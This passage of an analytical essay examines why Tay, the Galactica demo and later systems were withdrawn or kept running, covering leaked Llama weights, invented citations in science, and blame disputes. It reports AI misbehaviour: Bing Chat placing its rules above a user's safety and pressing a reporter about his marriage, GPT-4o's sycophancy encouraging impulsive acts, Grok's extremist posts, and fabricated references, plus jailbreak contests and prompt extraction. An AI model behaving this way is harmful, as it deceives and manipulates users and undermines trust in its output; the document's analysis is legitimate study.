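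A recall would also fail for practical reasons. Hugging Face user jacobthebanana converted the version with 6.7 billion weights to another format and posted it separately as *galactica-6.7b*. Its two files total about 13 gigabytes and fit on a cheap memory stick. In May 2025 Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, listed 276 copies of Galactica's code on GitHub, though these contain the software for running the model, not its weights. Meta would have no way to find the copies on private computers.

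Michael Black, whose thread was among the best-known criticisms of the demo, later approved of taking down the website while leaving the weights available to researchers. According to a 2024 newsletter by Naik for Analytics India Magazine, Black thought this arrangement made people see Galactica as a research prototype instead of a Meta product.

### What researchers did with the weights

Lin, Deng and colleagues (*GeoGalactica*, 2024) further trained the 30-billion-weight version of Galactica on 65 billion tokens of geoscience text, then on a million examples of questions and answers. They released weights from the first three-quarters of the training on geoscience text, so there are now versions of Galactica that Meta never held. Their paper includes its own warning about hallucination.

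Chemists had a reason to choose Galactica even after the demo closed, because its training text included two million molecules from PubChem, a public database, written as strings of characters between special markers. *Small Molecule Optimization with Large Language Models* describes Chemlactica, a model made by training the two smallest versions of Galactica further on 110 million PubChem molecules. *ModuLM* (2025), a toolkit for predicting how molecules interact, still offered two versions of Galactica among its seven language models.

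Larger versions of Galactica were not always much better. For *Chemical Language Model Linker* (2024), researchers connected various text models to a program that generates molecules. The smallest Galactica did about as well as SciBERT, an older model of similar size trained on about a thirtieth as much text, and the versions with 1.3 and 6.7 billion weights did only slightly better.

Other researchers studied Galactica itself. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), a study of training models repeatedly on the same text, concludes that Meta should have trained a much smaller model for more passes through the text. The paper's formulas came from experiments on ordinary web pages, though, and Meta's team had seen its largest model's predictions worsen at the start of the fifth pass. *An Evaluation on Large Language Model Outputs* (2023) examines how language models write and how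 much they copy from their training text, using the 30-billion-parameter version of Galactica, which researchers ran months after the demo had closed. Nobody outside Microsoft can run Tay, which is one reason its behavior during its 16 hours online is still hard to explain.

These are only the uses described in papers. Someone who used a copy of Galactica to produce fake articles would have no reason to say so, and nobody can count such cases. From early 2023, however, anyone who wanted to do this had better models to choose from.

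Large companies still publish model weights. The Next Web (2026) reported that the French company Mistral released the weights of Large 4 in late October 2026, and The Rundown AI (2026) reported that Amazon released the weights of Ergo on 1 December.

### Llama and the application form

Meta announced its next language model, Llama, on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion weights. According to Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), the company would decide case by case which researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could have it, to "maintain integrity and prevent misuse". The licence again ruled out commercial use.

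When someone asked LeCun why researchers had to fill in a form, he blamed the reaction to Galactica. He wrote that people "threw vitriol at our face" the last time Meta made a language model available to everyone, VentureBeat reported. Pineau said more calmly that if she were releasing Galactica today, "we would just manage the release".

The form was an odd answer to the Galactica critics. They had mostly objected to a website that gave false text to people who could not check it, and to how Meta advertised it. Meta dealt with that objection by offering no such website for Llama. But it also restricted Llama's weights, although Galactica's had caused far less trouble than the website. Meta's official reason for the restriction, preventing misuse, explains it better than LeCun's does.

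The restriction lasted about a week. Someone posted a download link on 4chan, the message board where users had organised against Tay, and copies spread through BitTorrent. BitTorrent has no central server to shut down, because downloaders send pieces of the file to each other. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would continue its open research despite the leak.

Meta tried to limit the spread by sending GitHub a copyright notice on 20 March 2023 about a repository called llama-dl, which it accused of hosting the model or helping people to download it (Meta, 2023). GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network that included llama-dl and its copies. This removed one convenient way to get the files, but it could not remove copies that people had already downloaded.

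Meta could send that notice because nobody had permission to redistribute Llama, whereas Galactica's Creative Commons licence allowed anyone to share it free of charge. Meta therefore had more legal power over leaked copies of Llama than over copies of Galactica, though that power was of little use.

### What an application form can control

A company that requires an application form knows who has asked for its model. It can refuse some applicants, make the others accept its terms, and stop handing out copies if a fault turns up in the first few days. But it can't control the files once they are on an applicant's computer.

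The weakness gets worse as the number of applicants grows. Suppose a company approves 1,000 people and each has only a 0.1% chance of leaking the files, through malice, carelessness or a stolen laptop. If these chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

So the company will probably lose control of the model, even though 999 out of every 1,000 applicants can be expected to behave perfectly. One leak is enough, because anyone can then get an identical copy. With ten applicants, the probability of a leak would be about 1%, but such a small release would be of little use to the research community.

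In June, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had chosen them, and what it had done to track the model since. They thought Meta should have known that Llama would spread, and asked whether the company had considered keeping the model on its own computers and letting researchers send requests to it.

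That would have prevented this kind of leak, but a researcher who can only send requests cannot look inside the model or retrain it. Meta had argued in its announcement that limited access to language models was holding back work on bias and hallucination, and the senators accepted that open models could help with such research.

Their letter also mentions Alpaca, a chatbot that Stanford researchers built from Llama. The researchers took it offline shortly after release because it gave false and troubling answers and, according to a Gizmodo headline cited in the letter, because of rising costs. The withdrawal, like Meta's in November, left the underlying model in circulation.

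Meta's caution did not last long. In July 2023 it released Llama 2 for commercial use.

### Why ChatGPT stayed online

OpenAI released ChatGPT 13 days after the Galactica demo closed. In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) warned of "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers", and users soon found them. *More Plausible Text, Familiar Failings*, an early report on the reaction, describes ChatGPT as having more finesse than its predecessors but the same weaknesses.

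ChatGPT also invented references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) collects the early evidence. In one test, ChatGPT gave five references on a medical topic, and none of the titles existed. In a 2023 study across 42 topics, Walters and Wilder found that 55% of the references from GPT-3.5, the family of models behind the original ChatGPT, were entirely made up, compared with 18% of those from the newer GPT-4. ChatGPT nevertheless reached an estimated 100 million monthly users within two months of its launch.

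Pineau suggested that timing played a part, since hallucinations surprised people in November 2022 and surprised few a year later. But the 13 days between the demo's closure and ChatGPT's launch were too short for the public to have got used to them.

A better explanation is that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT beyond the base model. OpenAI's trainers first wrote example conversations, playing both the user and the assistant, and the company trained the model on them. The trainers then ranked alternative answers from best to worst. OpenAI used these rankings to build a second program that scores answers, and adjusted the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores.

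OpenAI's announcement compares how ChatGPT and an earlier OpenAI model responded to a request to describe Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. The earlier model wrote that he was very excited to be there. ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506, then answered the question as a hypothetical. Galactica had accepted the same kind of false premise when given the prompt "Bears in space". A reporter for VentureBeat, disappointed by Galactica's antisemitic output, asked ChatGPT on launch day whether it knew any antisemitic jokes and was glad to find safeguards in place.

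The extra training therefore removed many of the outputs that had made Galactica look ridiculous or hateful, but it did not solve the problem that had worried Black. OpenAI explained that this stage of training had no source of truth to learn from, and that a more cautious model would also refuse questions it could answer correctly.

The two companies had also promised different things. OpenAI presented ChatGPT as a program to talk to and called it a "research preview", while LeCun had promised that Galactica would produce papers with relevant references. Both companies warned about errors, but when Galactica invented a reference, it failed at the task Meta had advertised. When LeCun accused Black in 2024 of having killed Galactica, Black answered that LeCun had killed it himself by making that promise, according to Naik. Black also doubted that the public distinguishes a demo from a product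 when Meta releases it with a slick website and a lot of hype.

ChatGPT's general audience probably helped it as well. Someone who asks for a birthday poem or a politer version of an email can judge the result at a glance, whereas a literature review may take days to check. But scientists also used ChatGPT and published its invented references, and OpenAI left it running.

The remaining difference is the willingness to put up with criticism, which OpenAI had planned for. It asked users to report bad answers, offered prizes of up to $500 in credits for feedback, and said it would update the model regularly. Meta was in a weaker position. Carpenter (2023), in *Meta’s A.I. chief says ChatGPT’s tech is ‘not particularly innovative.’*, recalls the bad press for both of Meta's earlier demos and notes that many observers thought Google was moving more slowly than OpenAI because it had more of a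 reputation to lose. Yet Meta had defended BlenderBot 3 after a similar outcry in August 2022, so a large company's fear for its reputation cannot be the whole answer. If LeCun is right that the Galactica team made the decision alone, eight tired people withdrew a demo that Meta might have defended.

The launches differed in all these ways, and two cases are too few to separate their effects. The difference in training seems the most important, because it made ChatGPT useful enough for people to forgive its errors. LeCun, who thought there was nothing revolutionary about the technology, conceded that it was "well put together". A company's willingness to bear criticism matters most in the first few days, before a system has many users who would miss it, and Meta withdrew Galactica in that period.

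### Invented references since 2022

In August 2024 LeCun declared the critics wrong, writing in a post that Naik quotes that scientific publishing "was not hurt by the availability of LLMs, let alone destroyed", and had if anything benefited. Black had called Galactica "potentially distorting and dangerous for science" and expected its text and false citations to slip into real papers, but he had not predicted that it would destroy scientific publishing. Marcus, Greenhill, and Snoswell and Burgess had been more worried about large numbers of fake papers.

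Black's forecast is the easier one to test, because anyone can check whether a cited paper exists. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises the largest such check of biomedical papers, by Topaz and colleagues in The Lancet, which found 4,046 invented references among 125.6 million in about 2.5 million papers. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, checked every paper from three language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, and *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) covers research on computing education. The number of invented references rose sharply in all three fields.

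| Publications | Earlier count | Later count |
|---|---|---|
| Biomedical papers | 1 paper in 2,828 (2023) | 1 paper in 277 (early 2026) |
| Language technology conferences | 1 paper in 357 (2024) | 1 paper in 39 (2025) |
| Largest computing education conference in the study | 3 references (2025) | 17 references (2026) |

The first two rows show the share of papers with at least one invented reference, and the third counts the references themselves. In a separate study of four collections of papers, Zhao and colleagues estimated that about 147,000 invented references appeared in 2025 and that most of the increase came after mid-2024. LeCun was therefore speaking near the start of the rise. His claim was defensible on the 2023 figures but is much harder to defend now.

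Peer review did not stop these references. Sakai and colleagues found them in more than 100 papers accepted by the EMNLP 2025 conference for its main programme or its second tier. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) cites GPTZero, a company that makes AI detectors, which reported over 100 more of these references in papers published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

Snoswell and Burgess warned in 2022 that tools like Galactica would reinforce existing patterns of citation. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* offers some support for this. It describes a test in which three newer models supplied the missing references in 166 machine-learning papers. Only about two-thirds of the suggested references existed, and those had a median citation count 1,326 higher than that of the papers originally cited. The test did not measure what scientists end up citing.

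Some of the more alarming figures may be unreliable. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of references in surveys of AI research were invented. The study later checked 50 surveys using their source files, revised the figure to about 0.14%, and attributed the original result to errors in how the software had extracted and classified citations.

When invented references are rare, even an accurate program can flag mostly real ones. Suppose 14 of 10,000 references are invented, and a program catches all of them but also misreads 1% of the real ones. It will flag about 114 references, of which about 100 will be real. *Testing Our Foundations* started with 464 suspicious references and confirmed only 30 after checking them by hand. The same caution applies to a report that 60 of 300 papers sampled from submissions to ICLR 2026, another AI conference,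 contained at least one hallucination. Reviewers could also still reject those submissions.

### How much this shows about fake science

An invented reference is good evidence that an author did not check it, and the sudden increase in such references suggests that language models are the cause. But an invented reference does not show that the research is fake. A doctor may run a careful trial, ask a chatbot to tidy the introduction and fail to notice that it has added a nonexistent paper. These counts would also miss a fictitious trial sold by a paper mill that checks its references.

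The evidence therefore supports Black's narrower forecast. Invented references have entered the scientific record, and in some fields they are no longer isolated cases. These counts do not show whether later authors copy the references into their own papers, as he also feared, and they do not measure the flood of fake papers that other critics expected.

Machine-written text is also a poor measure of fraud. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* refers to large studies showing that scientists now commonly write with language models, but many of them may only be improving their English. LeCun could be right that the models have helped science even if he was wrong that they have done no harm. Black told LeCun that he uses the models in his own research and wants safeguards and new ethics rules for publishing rather than a halt.

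Publishers and archives have begun to respond to the extra work. In October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, the largest preprint server in the field, stopped accepting review articles and position papers that had not passed peer review, because language models had made them quick to write. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* argues that adding references without checking that they exist is falsification, which the professional societies IEEE and ACM already treat as misconduct.

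None of this can be traced to Galactica. Its demo was open for two days, and anyone who wanted a model to write a paper could use ChatGPT less than two weeks later. LeCun asked Black whether keeping the demo open would have made the world a better place. That question cannot be answered from the figures since 2022, because they reflect a period in which millions of people had access to other models.

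## Who caused the failures: hostile users, critics or the companies

LeCun's question to Black in August 2024 was part of a quarrel over who was to blame for Galactica's failure. *Who Killed Galactica* (Naik, 2024) reports that LeCun blamed three people for killing the model: Black, Marcus and the software engineer Grady Booch, who had called it "little more than statistical nonsense at scale". Eight years earlier, people had argued about whether Twitter users or Microsoft had ruined Tay.

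Few people objected when Microsoft switched Tay off, so the argument was about who had made it abusive. The argument over Galactica was mostly about who had caused its closure. Critics may have caused it, but they did not cause the model to invent references.

### Microsoft's two answers

In his apology, Peter Lee blamed a "coordinated attack" by some users and also took "full responsibility for not seeing this possibility ahead of time". The two statements are compatible, because users can be at fault for an attack and a company for failing to guard against it. But Lee accepted responsibility only for a failure of foresight. He called Twitter the logical place to reach a very large group of users and did not describe choosing it as a mistake. He also did not mention the function that let users dictate Tay's posts.

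Some outsiders gave Microsoft credit for the apology. In *Bot authoring is not tool building*, Bryson (2016) wrote that the company had taken ownership of its mistake, though it should have known better because the established state of the art was higher. She contrasted Microsoft with Tony Veale, a maker of Twitter bots, who had told a symposium that anyone who held him responsible for his bots did not understand agency.

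Other critics put more of the blame on Microsoft. The blog Exploring Possibility Space (2016) collected analyses that blamed a poor list of blocked terms and badly filtered training text. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) quotes the designer Caroline Sinders, who wrote that if people can teach a bot to be racist, "that's a design flaw". She thought it was a large oversight to release a bot that talked only on Twitter, which had a long history of harassment. Zoë Quinn, whom Tay had insulted, said designers fail if they do not ask how someone could use their product to hurt people.

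Newspapers mostly repeated the part of the apology about the attack. In *Tay is you*, Suárez-Gonzalo, Mas-Manchón and Guerrero-Solé (2019) analysed 56 news stories in Spanish and English and found that 40% held Twitter users responsible, while 17% held Microsoft responsible. A third presented Tay as the victim, sometimes as a "baby robot", while only 12% presented the people its posts had insulted, such as Jews, black people and women, as victims. The researchers chose outlets that were popular or influential in Spain, and their stated period, April to November 2016, leaves out the first week of coverage.

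Suárez-Gonzalo and colleagues conclude that everyone who interacted with Tay shares responsibility for its behaviour, but that only Microsoft must account for it. They argue that users should answer for their own messages, not for Tay's. That division is hard to apply to the dictated posts, because a troll who told Tay to repeat a slogan wrote the words and wanted them on Tay's account. The troll's message and Tay's post are therefore nearly the same act.

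### Tay as a victim and as a threat

Neff and Nagy studied how Twitter users explained what had happened. They collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different person, posted between 23 March and 6 April 2016. They read the tweets for recurring themes, grouped them by wording and tone, and compared the impressions each researcher had formed separately.

A study of tweets about Tay found two broad reactions. Some people described Tay as a victim, a naive program that had met the ugly side of humanity. One wrote that it takes a village to raise a child, but that if the village is Twitter, the child turns out a racist troll. Another thought Microsoft had nothing to apologise for, because Tay had only held up a mirror. Other people saw Tay as a threat, compared it to the murderous machines of the *Terminator* films, and wrote that the technology was already slipping out of human control.

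The study shows the range of opinions but not how common each one was, because Neff and Nagy do not report how many tweets belonged to each theme. They also selected tweets about Tay's actions and personality, so people who saw Tay only as a faulty Microsoft product may be underrepresented.

Neff and Nagy find both explanations unsatisfying, since one puts all the blame on bad people and the other on runaway technology. They propose the term *symbiotic agency* for behaviour that people and a program produce together and that neither could produce alone. Their main evidence is XiaoIce, a chatbot that worked well on Chinese networks, which were less public than Twitter. They treat its code as functionally similar to Tay's. The comparison is suggestive, but different teams built the two chatbots, and the code may have differed more than Neff and Nagy assume.

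Their idea describes the dictated posts well, since each needed a troll to supply the words and a program to publish them, but it does not establish who should have prevented them. Microsoft could have changed the program, chosen another platform or started with fewer users, whereas thousands of strangers could not have agreed to behave.

### LeCun and Gelman on misuse

After the Galactica demo closed, LeCun complained that people could no longer have fun by "casually misusing it". He also shared a post sarcastically thanking Marcus for getting a useful demo removed. Andrew Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, replied in a blog post, *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism*, that Meta had made the decision and Marcus did not work for Meta. Gelman also asked what LeCun would have preferred, and doubted that he wanted outsiders to keep quiet so that a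 company would leave its demo online.

LeCun replied in the comments that the team had opened the demo so that people could "try it out, find weaknesses, and give feedback", and had closed it on its own initiative. He called some of the criticism informative, but he thought many critics had typed in requests about the benefits of antisemitism or of eating crushed glass and then announced the end of society. He compared this to demanding a ban on kitchen knives because someone could stab people with one. He added that most of the critics had never tried Galactica and that some had accused his colleagues of bad intentions.

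Gelman agreed that it was annoying when people joined in without having used the program, but he could not see how looking for a model's weaknesses differed from abusing it. He wrote that Meta did not intend anyone to request antisemitic articles, but other people might well want to produce them in bulk, so it was legitimate to test whether Galactica would generate them. He wished Meta would put the demo back online.

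Gelman had the stronger argument. A company that invites people to find weaknesses cannot reasonably complain when they test for offensive output. LeCun's examples of misuse also came from Greene, who was trying to get the worst text he could. They do not apply to Black, who had asked about his own field and was complaining about a failure in ordinary use.

Meta was partly responsible even for the silly requests. LeCun told Ernest Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, that Galactica was not meant for the quick trials people were sharing on Twitter. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, Davis replied that in that case the home page should not invite visitors to submit a title for a wiki article.

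LeCun had a stronger case when he defended his colleagues against the accusations. The team had published its poor results along with its good ones, and the bad launch did not show that it had acted dishonestly.

### How the two publics differed

The people who organised against Tay wanted to make it post abuse. According to a report in Fusion that Neff and Nagy cite, users of 4chan and 8chan exchanged screenshots of their private conversations with Tay and told each other how to make it repeat racist statements. They needed no special knowledge to do this, and readers needed none to recognise the results, such as praise of Hitler, as abusive.

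Galactica's best-known critics wanted to warn people about it. Greene and Chapman provoked the model on purpose, but they published its output as evidence against it. The critics saw each other's posts, and some compared results on forums, but apparently nobody called on others to flood the demo, as the 4chan post had done with Tay. Their expertise helped them catch errors that most people would miss. Everyone knows that there are no bears in space, but it takes someone who knows the research on 3D avatars to notice that a plausible paper on the subject does not exist.

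The two systems also differed in how their output reached other people. Tay posted publicly on Twitter, where anyone could come across an insult without having written to it. MIT Technology Review's *Why Microsoft Accidentally Unleashed a Neo-Nazi Sexbot* (2016) reported that Tay's account gained more than 50,000 followers within about a day. Tay also replied to private messages on Twitter and to users of the messaging apps Kik and GroupMe, but strangers saw those replies only if the user passed them on.

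Galactica always showed its text privately to one visitor, who then decided what to do with it. Most people who read its text on the benefits of eating glass did so because Greene had posted it with a warning. The public therefore saw Galactica's worst output mainly in the form least likely to deceive anyone.

In The Next Web's *Meta takes new AI system offline* (2022), Greene argued that people who spread misinformation do not explain how they made it. Someone who wanted to deceive people would therefore have left out the warning. LeCun had told him that the job of journalists and academics is to seek the truth and avoid being fooled. That may protect a newspaper with time to check a claim, but it does little for a parent who finds a scientific-looking article in a Facebook group.

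This difference affected what each company could know about the harm. Microsoft could read the abusive posts on Tay's account. Meta could at most have kept a record of the texts Galactica wrote, and could not see whether a visitor had deleted a text or pasted it into a thesis.

### Whether ordinary use would have exposed the faults

One way to divide the blame is to ask whether people using each system as its maker intended would have encountered the same fault. If so, the hostile users and critics only exposed it sooner.

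Galactica clearly failed in the kind of use Meta intended. Black, Snoswell and Burgess asked it about subjects they knew, as Meta hoped scientists would, and got wrong answers stated as fact. Meta's own tests had already shown that the model often got citations wrong.

Some ordinary requests to Galactica went reasonably well. A commenter on Gelman's blog asked it for an article on word embeddings, a method of representing words as lists of numbers, and posted the unedited result, which explains the basics competently. jilltxt's *Generating research papers reveals our cliches*, a scholar's blog post, describes a trial on the harms of machine vision. The scholar found a passage about the project's challenges not so much wrong as the sort of thing a new master's student might write, and thought the model had promise even though it made up references. Galactica was at its best on well-known material,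 such as word embeddings, but someone who used it for a week of real work with references would still have come across an invented one.

Tay is a harder case. A reporter who messaged Tay on the morning of the launch, unaware of any trouble, found the conversation futile (Public Radio Tulsa, 2016). Tay asked whether "Gluten Free" was a human religion. The question was harmless, but it suggests the same loose matching of words to context that may have produced Tay's denial of the Holocaust. Zo, which used the same core technology, later insulted the Quran in reply to a question about healthcare. Tay would therefore probably have given ordinary users an offensive answer eventually.

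Ordinary users would not have dictated racist slogans to Tay. Without the trolls, it might have stayed online for weeks with an occasional scandal, as Zo did for more than two years. The trolls made the abuse frequent and extreme within hours, so they deserve a large share of the blame for how bad that day was. Galactica's critics deserve no blame for its false text, because the model also produced it for friendly visitors.

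### Whether Microsoft should have seen it coming

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, told TechRepublic that what happened with Tay "was to be expected." He said a system that learns from its users will reflect their behaviour unless someone explicitly teaches it what is inappropriate. He recalled that IBM's Watson had started swearing after learning from Urban Dictionary, an online slang dictionary.

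In *Why We Should Have Seen That Coming* (2017), Wolf, Miller and Grodzinsky could quote warnings they had published in 2008 and 2011, so their claim that Tay's failure was predictable did not rest only on hindsight. Their argument is about "learning software", meaning any software that changes its program in response to its interactions. Its developers test one program, but after the launch users turn it into another that nobody has tested, so the developers cannot be sure how it will behave.

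Wolf and colleagues argue that Microsoft should have expected some behaviour it could not predict and reduced that risk before the release, though they do not claim it should have predicted this particular attack. They write that "ignorance of a program's future behavior is no excuse". They add that a university review board would probably have stopped the experiment because it exposed the public to unpredictable replies. They would have preferred a controlled trial with volunteers.

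The argument depends on Tay having changed in response to its users, which nobody outside Microsoft can confirm. It does not apply to the posts that users dictated through the repeat function, because those required no learning. The case against Microsoft is simpler for those posts, since a tester who tried to make Tay say something vile could have found the function in an afternoon.

Wolf and colleagues also think that people at Microsoft should have monitored Tay closely for at least the first 24 hours. They write that the public would then have seen none of the abuse, and that the attackers would have lost their "large public stage" because they could not have told whether they were succeeding. This would have worked only if someone approved every post before it appeared, and Tay posted too fast for that. Microsoft could have chosen to slow Tay down, though that would have made it less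 fun.

### Why the public finds what testers miss

Any company that opens a system to everyone must expect hostile users, but it cannot test every sentence that people might type. The public often finds failures that testers missed because it tries far more inputs.

Take a chatbot that fails on one in every 1,000 different tricks that people might try. A company hires 50 testers, who try ten tricks each, or 500 in all. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is

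1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39,

so the company will more likely than not conclude that its chatbot is safe. Then 20,000 people try five tricks each on the first day. They make 100,000 attempts, of which about 100 succeed.

Real users do even better than this because they do not work independently. Once a user posts a trick that works, thousands of people can repeat it within the hour, and others can vary it when the company blocks the original. The 4chan users did this with Tay. Galactica's critics also copied each other, although for them a second example mainly confirmed the first.

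*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public contest to make 22 AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, break their rules. Participants made 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 succeeded. That is only about one in 30, but a failed attempt takes little effort, and attacks that worked on one agent often worked on others.

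Anthropic tested a safeguard against dangerous questions with a closed group and then with the public. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking an early version. None of them found a single method that defeated it on all ten test questions. When Anthropic opened a later version to the public for a week in February 2025, four people got through all eight levels of the challenge, one of them with a single method that worked on every level. The larger crowd may not be the only reason they succeeded, because Anthropic had also made the later version less likely to refuse harmless questions.

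Participants in both contests could win money, so they may have tried harder than most users would. Tay's trolls had no prize to win, but having an audience may also have motivated them.

These results partly support the companies' answer. Even a careful developer will miss faults that a large crowd finds in a few days, so the public should not treat each fault as proof of negligence. The small volunteer test that Wolf and colleagues recommend would also miss many of them. Gelman told LeCun that unexpected reactions from outsiders are a good reason to release a public demo.

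Microsoft and Meta didn't need a crowd of users to find these flaws. One hostile tester could have found Tay's repeat function, and Meta's researchers had already measured how often Galactica cited the wrong paper.

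## 2023 to 2026: when switching off is harder than it was for Tay and Galactica

Since Microsoft withdrew Tay in 2016 and Meta closed the Galactica demo in 2022, several companies with full control over a faulty AI system have found it hard to switch off, or have chosen not to. Five conditions made it easy to end access to Tay and Galactica, and every later case lacks at least one of them.

### Why ending access was cheap in 2016 and 2022

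Microsoft and Meta ran Tay and the Galactica demo on their own computers, so each company could end access for everyone with a single decision. However, copies of Galactica's weights stayed in circulation.

Few people depended on either system, because both were withdrawn before anyone could build a business or a daily habit around them. Microsoft would have found it much harder to switch off XiaoIce in the month it withdrew Tay, since XiaoIce's 40 million users had had almost two years to get used to it.

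The faults showed within hours. Tay was publicly abusive on its first day, and the first complaint about Galactica reached LeCun less than six hours after the launch. A faulty system keeps doing damage until somebody stops it, so an early warning limits the damage.

Both systems also produced only words. Neither could spend money, fill in a form or change a file on someone else's computer.

Finally, both companies wanted to withdraw their systems. No court or regulator forced them to, and Meta could have defended Galactica as it had defended BlenderBot 3.

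The table applies these conditions to later cases involving Bing Chat (the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine), GPT-4o (an OpenAI model offered in ChatGPT), Grok (the chatbot that Elon Musk's xAI runs on X, formerly Twitter) and Claude (Anthropic's family of models).

| Case | Company ran the service | Few people depended on it | Fault showed within hours | Words only | Company wanted to stop |
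|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay and the Galactica demo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bing Chat, February 2023 | Yes | At first | No | Yes | No |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4o removal, August 2025 | Yes | No | No new fault | Yes | Until users protested |
| Grok's extremist posts, July 2025 | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Only for a few days |
| Grok's sexualised images, January 2026 | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
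| Claude's false police tip, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The companies had control in every case, so the difficulties must have come from the other conditions.

### Bing Chat, which Microsoft limited but kept running

Microsoft launched Bing Chat on 7 February 2023, almost seven years after Tay, and was more careful this time. Microsoft (2023) announced a limited preview with a waiting list, though it planned to let in millions of people within weeks.

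Some of them soon received strange replies. Bing Chat told Marvin von Hagen, who had published its hidden instructions, that its rules were more important than not harming him. During a two-hour conversation, it told the New York Times reporter Kevin Roose that it loved him and that he did not love his wife.

After the first week of the preview, Microsoft reported in *The new Bing & Edge*, a blog post for early users, that people in more than 169 countries were testing the chatbot and 71% had given its answers a thumbs-up. But in chats of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or slip into a tone that Microsoft had not intended. Microsoft thought that long chats confused the model about which question it was answering, and that the model tended to copy the user's tone. Microsoft had built Tay for social entertainment, but it admitted that it had not fully foreseen people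 using Bing's chat that way.

Ten days after the launch, Microsoft limited users to five turns per chat and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and its answer. This made little difference to most people, who found what they wanted within five turns, and only about 1% of chats ran to 50 messages or more. But Microsoft counted more than a million preview users in *The New Bing and Edge*, a post about the first month. If each had held just one chat and the proportion had stayed the same, about 10,000 chats would have reached 50 messages.

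The limit worked because the fault usually appeared only in long conversations. Meta could not have fixed Galactica this way, since an invented reference could appear in the first answer.

Users objected to the limit almost immediately. Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further* mentions a backlash on social media and quotes the Bing team's promise to bring back longer chats, starting with six turns per chat and 60 per day. Microsoft later allowed 30 turns. People had grown attached to a preview less than two weeks old, and some liked the conversations that had alarmed others.

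Microsoft took about a week to acknowledge the fault, but it probably had an earlier warning. In November 2022, 11 weeks before the launch, someone complained on the company's support forum about a test version that went by its code name, Sydney. According to the complaint, when the chatbot was threatened with being reported, it said that nobody would listen. Either nobody at Microsoft connected the complaint with the coming launch, or the company did not think it was serious enough to delay the release.

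Microsoft had strong reasons to keep Bing Chat online. In May 2023, it wrote that learning from the preview had been "critical to our success" (Microsoft, 2023). It could change the chatbot at any time, but it could not retract the conversations that users had published. In August 2024, a Twitter user showed that a Llama 3.1 base model from Meta could imitate Sydney, including a rant about Roose. The model had presumably learned this from articles and transcripts in its training text.

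### OpenAI takes GPT-4o back twice

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

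The fault came partly from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI had added to the measures that score a model's answers in training. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that adding the ratings and making other changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own, together weakened the main measure that had kept flattery in check.

The company began the update on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. This quickly reduced the problem without replacing the model. On Monday it started a rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours because engineers wanted to avoid causing new faults.

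This was a better remedy than Microsoft had for Tay. Nobody lost access to ChatGPT, and OpenAI already knew how the old version behaved with hundreds of millions of people. A company can do this only with a faulty update, because a first launch has no earlier public version to restore. Microsoft could at most have restored Tay as it was on the morning of 23 March, and that version may already have included the repeat function.

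The rollback could not undo what people had done on ChatGPT's advice. Someone who resigned on Saturday because the chatbot had praised the plan would not get the job back when OpenAI withdrew the update on Tuesday. OpenAI had not announced the update, so this person would have had no particular reason to distrust the praise.

In its second reversal that year, OpenAI restored a model instead of withdrawing one. When it introduced GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT. Users protested within hours. Some had built their work around GPT-4o, and others said they had lost a friend. Within about a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers, and later called the sudden removal a mistake.

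OpenAI could easily justify restoring GPT-4o because it had not removed the model over a newly discovered danger. A company that had found such a danger would have faced the same protests, and possibly stronger ones if the danger was flattery, because the people a chatbot flatters most successfully may also be the most determined to keep it.

OpenAI did retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model on a given day by then, though at ChatGPT's size that could be hundreds of thousands of people. The six-month wait had made the withdrawal much easier, but a company can wait that long only if the fault is mild.

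### Grok, whose owner preferred repairs

Grok is the system here most like Tay, because it replies in public on the same social network. On 8 July 2025 it praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed an update to code that fed instructions to the model. Grok was instructed not to worry about offending politically correct people and to match the tone of the posts it answered, so it copied the extremist views in some of them. The faulty update was active for 16 hours, as long as Tay was online.

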